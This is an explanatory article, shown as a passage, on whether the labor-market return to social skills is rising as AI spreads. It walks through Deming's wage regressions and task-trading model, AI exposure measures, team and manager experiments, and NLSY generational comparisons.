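# Is the wage premium for social skills rising as AI spreads? The evidence, including healthcare and legal pay

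## What is the social skills premium, and how is it measured?

The social skills premium is the extra pay associated with greater social skill among workers whose other measured traits are alike. Social skills are the ability to work with, understand, persuade and coordinate with other people. Economists also call the premium the return to social skills, and they estimate it from surveys that record people's earnings and personal traits. The best-known estimates come from David Deming's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017). He found that young US workers gained more from social skill in the 2000s than young workers had in the late 1980s and 1990s. He suggested that computers were part of the reason, because they took over routine work but handled human interaction badly.

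That reasoning is less secure now that AI systems converse fluently, and economists disagree about what follows. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, model the US labor market and predict that AI will lower the returns to verbal and social skills, mainly by making demanding tasks easier for less skilled workers. Autor (2026), in *Lecture 6 slides*, told economics students at MIT that interpersonal skills "may be rising in importance". Kim and Kwon (2024), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes*, found that even the earlier rise was largely among college-educated workers. The disagreement is partly about AI itself and partly due to people using the word "premium" for different quantities, which don't necessarily rise and fall together.

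### Three meanings of "premium"

In its narrowest sense, the social skills premium is the extra pay a person earns for their own social skill. If two nurses have the same schooling and the same years of ward experience, but one is better at calming patients and getting doctors to listen, the premium is the gap in their pay. Where a hospital pays nurses on a fixed scale, that gap may appear only when the more skilled nurse becomes a ward manager or moves to a better employer.

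People also use "premium" for the pay level of social-skill-intensive occupations, which demand a lot of coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness. This use compares jobs, such as the average pay of lawyers and data-entry clerks. Others use it for the growth of that pay, such as whether lawyers' wages rose faster than clerks' wages over the past five years.

The claim that social skills "pay more now" can be tested only once it is clear whether it refers to the level of pay, the growth of pay, or the return to a worker's own social skill. These can move differently. For example, lawyers' pay could stay high but grow more slowly than everyone else's, while the return to social skill among lawyers rises because the pay gap between the best negotiators and their colleagues widens.

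### The wage regression

Economists estimate the return to a person's own skill with a wage regression, an equation fitted to data on many workers at once. A simple version is:

ln(wage) = a + b·social + c·cognitive + controls

The left side is the natural logarithm of the hourly wage. A gap of 0.05 in log wages, or 5 log points, is a gap of about 5 percent whether the worker earns $15 or $150. On the right, *a* is a baseline, *social* and *cognitive* are the worker's skill scores, and the controls are traits such as age, sex, race and region. Researchers usually rescale each score so that one unit is one standard deviation. In a bell-shaped distribution, a person one standard deviation above the average scores higher than about 84 percent of people.

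The coefficient *b* is the social skills premium. With b = 0.055, workers with one standard deviation more social skill earn about 5.5 percent more than workers with the same cognitive score and background, or about $31.70 an hour instead of $30.

The figure of 0.055 is one of Deming's own estimates. It comes from the NLSY79, a US survey that has followed people who were young in 1979 through their working lives, and it depends heavily on what he holds constant.

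| What Deming holds constant | b | Extra pay on a $30 hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Background only (such as age, sex, race, region and year) | 0.107 | $3.39 |
| Background and cognitive skill | 0.055 | $1.70 |
| Background, cognitive skill, other "noncognitive" traits and years of education | 0.029 | $0.88 |

*b* falls from the first row to the second because sociable people in the survey also tend to score higher on the cognitive test. The correlation is 0.26, and one standard deviation of cognitive skill is associated with an increase of 0.206 in log wages. Multiplying the two gives 0.054, almost exactly the amount by which *b* falls. Roughly half of the raw premium was therefore a premium for cognitive skill.

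The last row is harder to interpret because it controls for education. It also includes a term that lets the two skills reinforce each other, so 0.029 is the return for a worker of average cognitive skill. Controlling for education makes sense if well-off families produce children who are both sociable and highly schooled. But if sociable teenagers stay in school longer because they get on well with teachers and classmates, part of what schooling earns them is a return to social skill, and the control removes it. The true figure could be higher or lower than 0.029, since none of these regressions can rule out the effects of unmeasured traits, such as family connections.

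### Measuring skill in people and in jobs

The social skills score is the weakest part of this method. Psychologists have tests of social ability, including one in which people judge what someone is feeling from a photograph of their eyes. Deming cites an experiment by Woolley and colleagues in which groups that did well on this test also performed better as teams, even after accounting for their members' intelligence. But when he wrote, no survey that followed adult workers over time included such a test. He built a substitute from four answers in the NLSY79: how outgoing respondents said they were as young adults, how outgoing they remembered being at age six, how many high school clubs they had joined, and whether they had played high school sports. For cognitive skill, he had scores from an actual test, the one the US armed forces give to recruits.

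Outgoing people are not always perceptive, and a shy nurse may read patients very well. The answers also date from youth, before respondents had developed social skills at work. Such errors usually pull *b* towards zero, and Deming accepts that his results may understate the importance of social skill. Small changes in the score also affect the estimate. To compare the 1979 group with a later one, the NLSY97, he had to limit the sample to ages 25 to 33 and drop clubs and sports from the score, because the later survey did not ask about them. With these changes, the return for the 1979 group was 0.020.

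Other researchers define social skill differently. Althoff and Reichardt use the same 1979 survey, but their social score combines the two questions about sociability with a scale of self-esteem and a scale of how much control people feel they have over their lives. Deming treats those two scales as a separate "noncognitive" trait and controls for it. A confident introvert would therefore score higher on Althoff and Reichardt's measure than on Deming's, so the two studies' estimates are not directly comparable.

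Military records offer larger samples. Autor reproduces results from Jokela and colleagues, who studied the personality tests that Finland gives its conscripts. The tests measured eight traits, and most of them, including sociability, had a rank correlation of about 0.1 to 0.2 with earnings at age 30. The tests cover only men, and the researchers could not check whether men who scored high on sociability were sociable in daily life.

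For occupations, researchers turn to O\*NET, the US government database that rates the skills and tasks of each occupation, largely from surveys of workers. It covers 35 skills on a scale from 1 to 7, with examples to fix the levels. For reading comprehension, level 2 means following step-by-step instructions for filling in a form. Deming averages four items:

- coordination, or adjusting one's actions to those of others
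- negotiation, or bringing people together and trying to reconcile their differences
- persuasion, or getting others to change their minds or behavior
- social perceptiveness, or noticing how others react and understanding why

He then converts the average into a rank, so an occupation that scores 8 out of 10 ranks higher than about 80 percent of jobs in 1980.

These ratings describe what a job requires, not how skilled its workers are. A trial lawyer and a lawyer who drafts pension contracts get the same score. Deming also applies ratings from 1998 to all of 1980 to 2012, so his data can show workers moving into more social occupations but not an occupation becoming more social. O\*NET also doesn't rate the skills needed for each task, so Althoff and Reichardt used language models to answer the O\*NET questionnaire for individual tasks.

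The four items also mix two kinds of social skill. A nurse uses social skill with colleagues when handing over a shift clearly, and with a client when persuading a frightened patient to accept treatment. Skill with colleagues lowers coordination costs, which are the output lost when people divide work and have to explain it to one another. Deming's theory is about this kind of skill. He suggests that it extends to health care, teaching, consulting and legal services if the customer is seen as a partner in production, and that social skill matters there when the outcome is uncertain and the worker has to fit the service to the client. The distinction matters for doctors and lawyers because AI could reduce the need for handovers between colleagues without changing conversations with clients, or the reverse.

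### Pay levels and pay growth

High pay in a social occupation is weak evidence of a social skills premium. Surgeons talk to patients and lead teams, but they also train for many years and need a license, and limited training places keep the profession small. Any of these could explain their pay even if hospitals placed no value on social skills. Katz (2025) argues in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* that pay gaps in general reflect the supply of skills and institutions such as unions and minimum wages, as well as what employers want. Supply matters for social skills too. In the Finnish data, average sociability rose by about 0.6 standard deviations between men born in 1962 and those born in 1976, and a trait that becomes more common should earn less unless demand for it also grows.

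One way to address the problem is to follow the same person from job to job, since their schooling and personality stay largely the same. When Deming did this with the 1979 survey, an average worker earned only about 0.4 percent more after moving to an occupation ranked 10 percentiles higher in social skill. Differences in average pay between occupations can be many times larger.

Another way is to look at changes. Relative wage growth is the growth of an occupation's pay minus the growth of pay across all occupations over the same years. With invented numbers, suppose that physical therapists' hourly pay rises from $40 to $44 while average pay rises from $25 to $28:

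Wage growth: therapists (44 − 40) / 40 = 10 percent; all occupations (28 − 25) / 25 = 12 percent  
Relative wage growth: 10 − 12 = −2 percentage points

The therapists' pay rose, but it fell relative to the comparison group's. Comparing the two groups cancels out inflation, which affects both, and a licensing rule that stayed the same throughout. It doesn't cancel out a new shortage of therapists or a change in who holds the job. If clinics stop hiring beginners, average pay rises even if no individual therapist earns more.

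### AI exposure

To link pay to AI, researchers measure each occupation's "AI exposure", or how much AI bears on it. They base this measure either on what AI could do or on what people are using it to do.

The standard score of the first kind comes from Eloundou and colleagues, who rated O\*NET tasks in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality, 0.5 if that would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks, which some researchers weight by working time. With that weighting, a hypothetical paralegal who spends half the week drafting (1), 30 percent searching the firm's internal files (0.5) and 20 percent meeting clients (0) has an exposure of 0.50 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65. The half credit is a convention, and the paralegal would score 0.50 with no credit or 0.80 with full credit.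 In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) found that this choice decides whether their index counts more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 score, and they argue that no data can settle how much credit to give. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) points out that the 2023 score is not a record of workers using AI. An older measure, the AIOE of 2021, starts from the human abilities an occupation draws on.

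The second kind of score starts from these records. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, count a task as covered if it is feasible by the 2023 ratings and appears often enough in work-related Claude traffic. They give full weight to automated use and half weight to use in which a person works alongside the model. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94 percent of tasks were feasible for AI by the 2023 ratings, while 33 percent counted as covered. Authorizing drug refills is fully exposed in theory, but they had not seen Claude do it. Legal constraints and required human checks can keep a feasible task out of the usage data.

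Both kinds of score can mislead in professions where contact with clients matters most. Mouchel and colleagues suspect that the 2023 score of 48 percent for general pediatricians is too high, and that Claude data understate AI use by lawyers, who often work with specialized legal products. Usage data also depend on who the users are. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computer and mathematical workers produce 32 percent of consumer conversations with Claude but make up 3.4 percent of US employment. When they replaced only Claude's consumer data with its business data, the estimated effect of exposure on employment changed sign. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) treats the two kinds of score as complements that "answer different questions". That is reasonable, but the usage score is not an independent check on the 2023 ratings, because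 a task they put at zero can never count as covered, however many people use Claude for it.

Neither kind of exposure score was designed to measure the social side of a job. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.34 between the importance of active listening and observed exposure across 744 occupations. This may not mean that AI is moving into social tasks, because reading and writing have slightly higher correlations and many jobs that need listening also need them. Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, finds that existing scores mainly track how cognitively complex a job is and are almost unrelated to its relational side when other job characteristics are held constant.

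Exposed jobs also pay more to begin with. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.27 to 0.54 between AI-specific exposure scores and occupational wages. In *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), which uses the AIOE, workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations earned 65 log points (about 92 percent) more than those in the least exposed quarter before ChatGPT appeared. But 71 percent of workers in the most exposed quarter had college degrees, against 9 percent in the least exposed. Anyone comparing pay in exposed and unexposed jobs therefore has to account for schooling before attributing the difference to AI or social skills.

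## Why would social skills raise pay?

A wage regression can show that socially skilled people earn more, but not why. Deming explains the premium with an idea from international trade theory: two countries gain when each makes what it is relatively good at and buys the rest. In his model, two co-workers trade tasks in the same way, and social skills reduce what they lose in the exchange.

### Trading tasks

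An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Two people make a product that needs one unit of task A and one unit of task B. In an hour, worker 1 can make 4 units of A or 1 unit of B, and worker 2 can make 1 unit of A or 4 units of B. If they work alone, each spends most of the hour on the task they are worse at. Worker 1 spends 12 minutes making 0.8 units of A and 48 minutes making 0.8 units of B, finishing 0.8 products. Worker 2 does the reverse and also finishes 0.8.

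If each person does only what they are good at, the pair makes 4 units of A and 4 of B, enough for 2 products each. Output is two and a half times as high, even though neither has become faster at either task, because they no longer spend time on work that the other does four times as fast.

In practice the exchange has a coordination cost, because people wait for each other and redo work that one of them misunderstood. Suppose the pair loses a share *d* of everything they exchange. Worker 1 makes 4 units of A, keeps *x* of them and sends the remaining 4 − *x* to worker 2, and worker 2 sends back the same number of units of B. Of these, (1 − *d*)(4 − *x*) arrive in usable form. Worker 1 needs as many units of B as of A, so:

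x = (1 − d)(4 − x), which gives x = 4(1 − d) / (2 − d)

If a quarter is lost in trade, each worker finishes 1.71 products an hour, and if half is lost, 1.33. At *d* = 0.75, each finishes 0.8, the same as working alone, so trade no longer helps. In an hour, worker 1 can make 1 unit of B, or make 4 units of A and trade them for 4(1 − *d*) units of B. Trading gets worker 1 more B only when *d* is below 0.75.

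In this account, social skill is whatever lowers *d*. A pair that cuts its losses from three quarters to one quarter more than doubles its output, even though both people perform every task at the same speed as before.

### Deming's equations

Deming's model has a continuous range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1, instead of two. A worker's output on task *i* is:

y(i) = A · α(i) · l(i)

Here *l(i)* is the time spent on the task. *A* is cognitive skill, which raises output on every task in the same proportion, and *α(i)* is the worker's particular talent for task *i*. Cognitive skill is therefore average productivity, and two people with the same average can still be good at different things. The final product needs all the tasks:

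Y = exp( ∫₀¹ ln y(i) di )

This is a geometric average, so a worker who neglects any part of the job drags down the whole. Deming then lines up the tasks from worker 1's greatest relative strength to worker 2's, and assumes that the ratio of their productivities is:

γ(i) = (A₁ / A₂) · exp( θ(1 − 2i) )

The parameter *θ* sets how much the two workers' strengths differ from task to task. Suppose they have equal cognitive skill. If *θ* is 0, they are equally good at every task and have no reason to trade. If *θ* is 1, each is 2.7 times as productive as the other at their own best task, and if *θ* is 2, each is 7.4 times as productive.

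Each worker also has a social skill *S* between 0 and 1. Deming suggests thinking of it as the probability that a worker correctly communicates what they are good at. When two workers trade, the share of the work that survives is S\* = S₁ · S₂, which corresponds to 1 − *d* in the example. Trade economists call such a loss an iceberg cost, as if part of the cargo melted on the way. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1992 that coordination costs limit how far people specialize, but they treated these costs as a feature of an economy or an industry. Deming treats them as a trait of the individual, so a worker with lower costs can earn more.

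In equilibrium, each worker does the tasks at their own end of the range for both of them. In the middle, where their talents are too similar to cover the loss from trading, each does their own work. The share of tasks in this middle zone is:

share not traded = −ln(S\*) / θ

Deming illustrates this with S\* = 2/3. The workers do 41 percent of tasks themselves at *θ* = 1 and only 20 percent at *θ* = 2. If the formula gives a share above 1, they don't trade at all. Under his wage equations, equally able workers at *θ* = 1 produce 28 percent more by trading freely than by working alone, but losing a third of what they exchange cuts that gain to 9 percent. At *θ* = 2, the gain is 65 percent with free trade and 37 percent with the loss.

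Deming assumes that identical firms compete for workers and pay each of them the full market value of their output. His model therefore explains why social skill makes people productive, but not why employers pay for the extra productivity. He also assumes that communication only takes time away from production, so if two workers have the same output, the one who spends more time in meetings has less social skill.

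### What the model predicts

The model predicts that social skill raises pay at any given level of cognitive skill. It also predicts how this return varies between people and between jobs, and the two-task example shows both patterns. In the table, the second pair is twice as fast as the first at both tasks. The third pair matches the first pair's output when working alone, but its members are more alike: each makes 2 units of their better task or 1⅓ of the other.

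| Products per worker per hour | Alone | Half lost in exchange | A quarter lost | Gain from cutting the loss from half to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair (4 or 1) | 0.80 | 1.33 | 1.71 | 0.38 |
| Twice as fast at both tasks (8 or 2) | 1.60 | 2.67 | 3.43 | 0.76 |
| More alike (2 or 1⅓) | 0.80 | 0.80, no trade | 0.86 | 0.06 |

The same improvement in social skill adds twice as much output for the faster pair, because they have more to exchange. Deming calls this complementarity between cognitive and social skill. His account differs from models in which social skill and other traits are each rewarded separately.

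However, the complementarity is in dollars, not percentages, since both pairs' output rises by 29 percent. Deming notes that his equations imply no complementarity when wages are in logs, as they are in his regressions. Yet he finds that the return to social skill is 1.9 log points higher for workers one standard deviation above average in cognitive skill. This complementarity is stronger than the model predicts, so something outside the model may contribute to it, such as employers choosing able and sociable people for management.

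The third row shows why social skill should pay more where work is less routine. A routine task has one established way of doing it, so it matters less who does it, and workers gain little by swapping tasks. A manager or consultant faces a changing mix of problems that suit different people. Deming can't measure *θ* directly, so he uses two O\*NET questions about how automated a job is and how much it involves repeating the same activities. He expects socially skilled people to move into less routine jobs and to gain more than others when they do. If computers make all jobs less routine over time, the return to social skill should also grow in every occupation, which is how he explains the rise he reports between the two NLSY surveys.

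Enjoying social interaction can explain why people take sociable jobs, but it can't explain why those jobs would pay a premium. The economists Alan Krueger and David Schkade found that gregarious workers choose jobs with more social interaction, and suggested that these workers enjoy it. People who enjoy a job will accept less money for it, so if employers placed no value on social skill, sociable jobs should pay less than comparable solitary ones.

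### The customer as joint producer

The two traders don't need to have the same employer. Deming treats the customer as a partner in production, which puts the patient or client in the place of the second worker. A patient knows when the pain started and is the only one who can take the tablets every day. A client knows what happened and what settlement they would accept. The doctor and the lawyer contribute the diagnosis and the law. Some of the value disappears when the patient leaves out a symptom or misunderstands the dose. A doctor who learns little from the conversation can order more tests, which is the medical equivalent of working alone.

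Deming gives this idea only a few sentences and doesn't derive it from the model. For the model to apply, the customer has to contribute something that the professional can't easily replace. A surgery patient contributes before and after the operation, but while the patient is unconscious the surgeon depends on colleagues. Deming also requires that the service be fitted to the client, which excludes some work. A flu vaccination is much the same for everyone, whereas treatment for chronic pain depends on how the patient lives and what they are willing to try. In law, a standard will and a disputed custody case differ in the same way. If the model is right, the return to social skill should therefore vary within a profession by type of case.

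The way Deming combines the two people's skills is less convincing here. He multiplies them, so improving one person's skill helps most when the partner already communicates well. That may be reasonable for two engineers, but a nurse's skill probably makes the most difference with a patient who is frightened or confused. The model also doesn't cover cases where the conversation is part of the service. Someone who has just received a cancer diagnosis may value the half hour a doctor spends explaining it, but Deming's model treats that half hour only as lost working time.

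Payment is the hardest condition to meet. In the model, two co-workers each earn the value of what they produce, so it could be right that social skills improve professional work but wrong that they raise professional pay. In a clinic, the patient gets most of the gain, as better health, and the doctor earns more only if someone pays more for it. An insurer that pays a fixed fee per visit pays the same whether the doctor listens well or poorly. A lawyer who bills by the hour and gets the facts in one meeting instead of three earns less from that case, unless the client comes back or recommends the lawyer to others. A lawyer who takes a percentage of the award keeps part of the gain directly.

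### Do socially skilled people make teams more productive?

Wage data can't separate Deming's mechanism from others, such as employers liking outgoing people. In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) looked for the mechanism in a laboratory. Their 255 participants first worked alone on three kinds of problem: memorizing words, pictures and stories; finding the highest value of an unknown function by guessing; and recognizing patterns in shapes. They also took the test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. The researchers then randomly assigned them to groups of three to solve similar problems together. Most participants worked in four different groups over two visits.

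Weidmann and Deming predicted how well each group would do from its members' individual scores. One group might beat its prediction through luck or good chemistry, but if groups repeatedly did so when a particular person joined, that person was probably the reason. They call such people team players. Someone one standard deviation above average as a team player raised the group's score by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65 percent of the effect of an equal difference in skill at the task itself.

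People who did well on the eyes test tended to be better team players. The correlation was modest, at 0.16, partly because each person worked in only four groups, which gives a rough measure of their contribution. IQ, education, age and gender made no detectable difference once the researchers had accounted for skill at the tasks. When the researchers combined the eyes test and the team-player measure into one social skills score, it predicted performance on a new code-breaking task about as well as IQ did, although only 85 groups attempted that task.

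The experiment is good evidence that some people raise the output of those around them. It is weaker support for the wage studies, because Deming's survey score rests largely on how outgoing people said they were, and extraversion didn't predict who was a team player in the experiment (the correlation was −0.02). Outgoing people may earn more for some reason other than making teams better, or outgoingness may help in ways that a short laboratory task can't capture, such as building trust over years.

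Weidmann and Deming also tested task trading itself. In the memory problem, each group could decide who would memorize the words, the pictures and the stories, and the members knew from their earlier results what they were good at. Groups with more social skill didn't divide the work any better. The model implies that social skill is worth more in combination with cognitive skill, but the researchers didn't find that either. The test was weak because even the best division of the work improved scores only slightly, and the tasks were simple compared with most jobs.

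The researchers did find signs that team players get others to try harder. On the shapes problem, 5 percent of groups with a good team player handed in their answers early, compared with 13 percent of other groups, and groups that rushed scored lower. On the memory problem, people remembered more when their teammates had done well on the eyes test, even though each person was memorizing different material. Participants received a fixed payment however well they did, so encouragement may have mattered more than it would in a workplace with bonuses.

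If social skills raise pay mainly by motivating colleagues, there is much less reason to expect a higher return in less routine jobs, because someone who keeps others motivated is useful in a warehouse as well as in a consulting firm. A higher return in less routine jobs would then need a different explanation.

### Managers who raise sales

Dividing up the work is a larger part of a manager's job. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (2025; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026), Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues adapted the experiment to teams with a manager. Each manager and two workers solved numerical, spatial and analytical problems together. The team's score was its lowest score on the three types, so the manager had to notice which type was falling behind and move people to it. Each manager led four randomly assigned teams.

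A manager one standard deviation above average raised the team's score by 0.22 standard deviations, after the researchers accounted for everyone's skill at the problems. The division of labor mattered in this experiment. Teams whose managers always started with the best match of people to problems scored half a standard deviation higher than teams whose managers never did. Good managers also caught bottlenecks more often, and their workers solved problems faster. These results support the central idea of Deming's model better than the earlier experiment did.

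But among managers whom the researchers had chosen by lottery, skill at reading emotions, as measured by the eyes test, had almost no correlation with performance (−0.02). The best predictors were fluid intelligence and the Assignment Game, a test in which players allocate resources and have to work out who has the comparative advantage in what. O\*NET includes both coordination and social perceptiveness among its four social skills, but in this experiment people could be good at organizing other people's work without being especially good at judging how they felt.

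The researchers then studied store managers at a large grocery chain in South America, using sales from February 2020 to May 2022. The chain moves managers between stores, so the researchers could compare a store's sales before and after a better manager arrived. They estimate that a manager one standard deviation above average raises a store's annual sales by 25 percent, or $4.1 million. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because headquarters did not move managers at random, and only 13 percent of the 225 managers surveyed had worked in more than one store during the period. Scores on the Assignment Game again predicted performance. Managers who scored higher on the eyes test did slightly worse, but that comparison included only 94 managers, so the difference could easily be chance.

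In the notes to a 2026 podcast episode, Deming estimates that a good manager adds $180,000 to $240,000 a year to this chain's profit, and writes that the manager "was paid a small fraction of it". The episode is part of a series in which he forecasts that social skills will gain value as AI spreads. The profit figure is much lower than the sales figure because most of the extra revenue goes on stock and other costs. If both figures are for the same manager, the chain keeps about 4 to 6 cents of each extra dollar of sales as profit. Performance pay made up 30 to 40 percent of these managers' pay but did not close the gap between their pay and the profit they added.

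### Why pay can fall short of productivity

Other retail and restaurant chains show the same gap. *Do Managers Capture the Value They Create?* (De Stefano, Bidwell and Camuffo, 2022) followed 441 managers of an Italian restaurant chain for eight years. About a quarter of the managers changed restaurants each year, so the researchers could separate a manager's effect on profit from the restaurant's. Managers who consistently made more profit received about 0.5 percent of the extra profit as pay. The researchers cite estimates of 10 to 50 percent for brokers and salespeople and about 60 percent for top executives.

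In Deming's model this can't happen, because a rival firm would offer an underpaid manager more. De Stefano and colleagues found some evidence that the restaurant managers had few other employers to go to, but more evidence that the chain couldn't tell who its best managers were. A restaurant's profit depends on its location, staff and season as well as its manager, and headquarters often failed to separate these effects. *Management Economics in a Large Retail Company* reports a similar result for 245 British stores, where managers with better commercial awareness achieved up to 13.9 percent higher sales per worker but didn't earn more. The paper attributes this to skills that are useful only within the company, which would also leave managers without a better offer elsewhere.

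Suppose each finished product in the two-task example is worth $20 after materials. Cutting the loss in exchange from half to a quarter adds 0.38 products, or about $7.60, an hour for each worker. Under competition, that money goes to the workers. If they kept only 0.5 percent, the restaurant managers' share, they would get about 4 cents an hour.

Social skill is especially easy for employers to overlook because its results appear in other people's work. In the memory experiment, socially perceptive teammates raised an individual's score. A manager who looked only at individual results would have credited that person rather than the teammates who helped. A hospital that counts the patients each nurse sees would likewise credit the colleagues of a nurse whose clear handovers save them an hour a day, rather than the nurse.

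Pay can also exceed what a person contributes. In half the sessions of the managers' experiment, Weidmann and colleagues gave the manager's job to the people who had said they wanted it most. These managers' teams did about 0.1 standard deviations worse than teams whose managers were chosen by lottery, although the estimate is imprecise. Extraverted participants had a stronger wish to manage, but among those who got the job by asking for it, the more extraverted performed worse. If firms promote people who put themselves forward, some of extraverted workers' extra pay may reflect their readiness to ask.

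Employers do notice ability, however. Among the 73 managers whose LinkedIn career records the researchers found, those who had performed one standard deviation better in the laboratory had received 0.16 more promotions a year, against an average of 0.25. What employers pay for social skill thus depends on what it produces, how well they can see it, and how many of them compete for it. The premium could rise because firms had become better at recognizing good team players, even if those people were no more productive, or it could stay flat while their contribution grew.

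## Did the premium rise before generative AI?

The social skills premium probably rose between the 1980s and the mid-2010s, though the measured increase in pay is small and researchers disagree about which workers received it. Deming argues that it rose, using census records to track jobs that demand social skill and what they pay. He also uses the two NLSY surveys, which follow individuals, to test whether sociable workers had a larger pay advantage in the 2000s than a generation earlier.

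### Jobs that need social skill

Deming combined the 1998 O\*NET ratings with US censuses from 1980 to 2000 and household surveys for later years. He split occupations into those above and below the median for social skill, then split them again by how much mathematical reasoning and knowledge the work takes.

| Occupation group | Change in share of US jobs, 1980–2012 (percentage points) | Growth in real median hourly wage, 1980–2012 |
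|---|---|---|
| High math, high social | +7.2 | about 26 percent |
| Low math, high social | +4.6 | shown only in a chart |
| High math, low social | −3.3 | 5.9 percent |
| Low math, low social | −8.5 | shown only in a chart |

The employment share of social-skill-intensive occupations therefore rose by 11.8 percentage points in total. The last employment figure is calculated from the others, because changes in share must sum to zero.

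Growth in social jobs doesn't seem to have been just growth in skilled jobs, many of which need both math and social skills. Math-heavy jobs with little social contact, which include many in science and engineering, lost ground. A shortage of qualified people is an unlikely explanation for that loss, because it should have driven up pay. Pay in those jobs rose by less than 0.2 percent a year over the 32 years, compared with about 0.7 percent a year in jobs that needed both math and social skills. When a group of jobs gains both workers and pay, the most likely reason is that employers wanted more of that work.

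The pattern holds when Deming moves the cutoffs away from the median. Social jobs still grow strongly when he leaves out managerial, health care and education occupations, and when he accounts for changes in the sex, education and industry of the workforce. He concludes that offshoring, trade and the move towards services explain only some of the shift.

Much of the shift toward social skills had happened by 2000. Deming's measure of the social skill content of US jobs rose by 24 percent between 1980 and 2012, but by only about 2 percent after 2000. The equivalent measure for math rose by about 11 percent over the whole period but fell after 2000, which explains most of social skill's gain relative to math in those later years. Employment in jobs that combine the two, however, grew faster after 2000 than before. Managers, teachers, nurses, therapists, physicians and lawyers were among the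 fastest-growing professional occupations between 2000 and 2012.

Census data can't show whether socially skilled people earned more than others in the same job. They also leave some doubt about what employers wanted, because most jobs that need social skill involve little routine work (the two O\*NET scores have a correlation of −0.68). Another problem is that most studies of occupations assume that an occupation's workers and tasks stay the same over time, so they count every change in its relative pay as a change in the return to skill (Lochner, Park and Shin, 2025, *The Evolution of Unobserved Skill Returns in the U.S.*).

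### Young workers in two generations

The NLSY comparison comes closer to the return to a person's own skill. Deming took people aged 25 to 33 from both surveys. The first group reached those ages mainly in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the second between 2004 and 2012. He fitted one equation to both:

ln(wage) = a + b·social + g·(social × later) + the same two terms for cognitive skill + controls

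The variable *later* is 1 for members of the 1997 survey and 0 for everyone else. The return to social skill is therefore *b* + *g* for members of the 1997 survey and *b* for everyone else, so *g* is the change.

The social skills score comes from two questions in each survey. The 1979 group answered the two sociability questions on a four-step scale from "extremely shy" to "extremely outgoing". The 1997 group rated on a seven-step scale how far they agreed that they were extraverted or enthusiastic, and how far they agreed that they were reserved or quiet. These newer questions come from a standard inventory of the "Big Five" personality traits, which include extraversion. Deming measured cognitive skill with the armed forces test, which both groups had taken, using scores that other economists had adjusted for changes in the test's format and in test-takers' ages.

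| Effect of one standard deviation more skill | 1979 group | 1997 group | Change (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social skill, on log wage | 0.020 | 0.037 | +0.017 (0.008) |
| The same, with education held constant | 0.015 | 0.034 | +0.019 (0.008) |
| The same, with education and other noncognitive traits held constant | 0.011 | 0.027 | +0.016 (0.008) |
| Cognitive skill, on log wage | 0.203 | 0.151 | −0.052 (0.008) |
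| Social skill, on the chance of full-time work | 0.007 | 0.030 | +0.023 (0.004) |
| Cognitive skill, on the chance of full-time work | 0.068 | 0.076 | +0.008 (0.004) |

For someone on $30 an hour, the extra pay that goes with one standard deviation of social skill nearly doubled, from about 61 cents to $1.13, but cognitive skill still paid about four times as much. The rise is 1.7 log points with a standard error of 0.8, so it could plausibly be anything from 0.1 to 3.3. The estimate barely changes when Deming holds education and other noncognitive traits constant. It is slightly larger among men alone, so women's growing participation in paid work is unlikely to explain the rise.

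The result for employment is much firmer. An additional standard deviation of social skill raised the chance of working full time by 0.7 percentage points in the first group and 3.0 points in the second, against an average of about 85 percent. This affects the wage estimate too, because the wage figures cover only full-time workers. If unsociable people increasingly need some other strength to get a full-time job, those in the wage data will be unusually able in other ways, and the pay gap between them and sociable workers will look too small. Deming therefore treats his wage estimate as a lower bound, given assumptions about who works that he considers reasonable.

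In the full 1979 survey, Deming found an extra return for people who are high in both cognitive and social skill. In the comparison's younger sample, that extra return is close to zero in each generation. Deming attributes the difference to the narrower age range and the shorter social skills score.

Deming also followed people as they changed jobs. In the 1979 group, moving to an occupation ranked 10 percentiles higher in social skill made almost no difference to a young worker's pay. In the 1997 group, the same move raised pay by 2.1 percent. Over the same period, the gain from moving into more mathematical work roughly halved. The evidence is weaker that socially skilled people came to gain more than others from moving into social jobs. Their additional advantage grew by 0.4 log points (standard error 0.3), or by 0.7 log points (standard error 0.4) when Deming allowed for the math content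 of jobs.

### Did the return change, or only the questions?

Because the two groups answered different questions, the rise could come from better measurement. Suppose that the true return was the same in both generations, at 4 log points for one standard deviation of sociability. If the old questions correlated 0.5 with true sociability and the new ones 0.9, a simple regression would show returns of 2.0 and 3.6 log points, which are almost exactly Deming's figures.

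Kim and Kwon could check whether the change of questions exaggerated the rise, because the 1979 group answered the newer personality questions in 2014. They studied men aged 23 to 33 and divided them by education. With the original questions, the return for college-educated men rose by 6.5 log points between the two generations. With identical questions, it rose by 4.4 points (standard error 1.9), from 3.1 to 7.5. This suggests that the change of questions accounted for about a third of the original increase. For men with only a high school education, they found no rise with either set of questions.

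This check is also imperfect, because members of the 1979 group answered the new questions at ages 49 to 57, decades after they earned the wages in the comparison. If success at work had made some of them more outgoing, their answers would overstate the early return and hide part of the rise. The answers would instead understate the early return and exaggerate the rise if their personalities had changed since their twenties for reasons unrelated to that success.

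### Which workers gained?

Kim and Kwon's main finding is that the return to social skill rose for college-educated men but not for high school graduates. Across all the men in their sample, it rose from 1.8 log points in 1982–1998 to 4.4 in 2003–2013. Among the college-educated it rose from 1.0 to 7.5, while among high school graduates it stayed at 2.4. Between 1990 and 2010, the share of college-educated men in jobs that need both math and social skill also rose, from 39 to 47 percent. For high school graduates that share stayed just under 22 percent, and those who left the least skilled jobs mostly went into work that needs social skill but little math.

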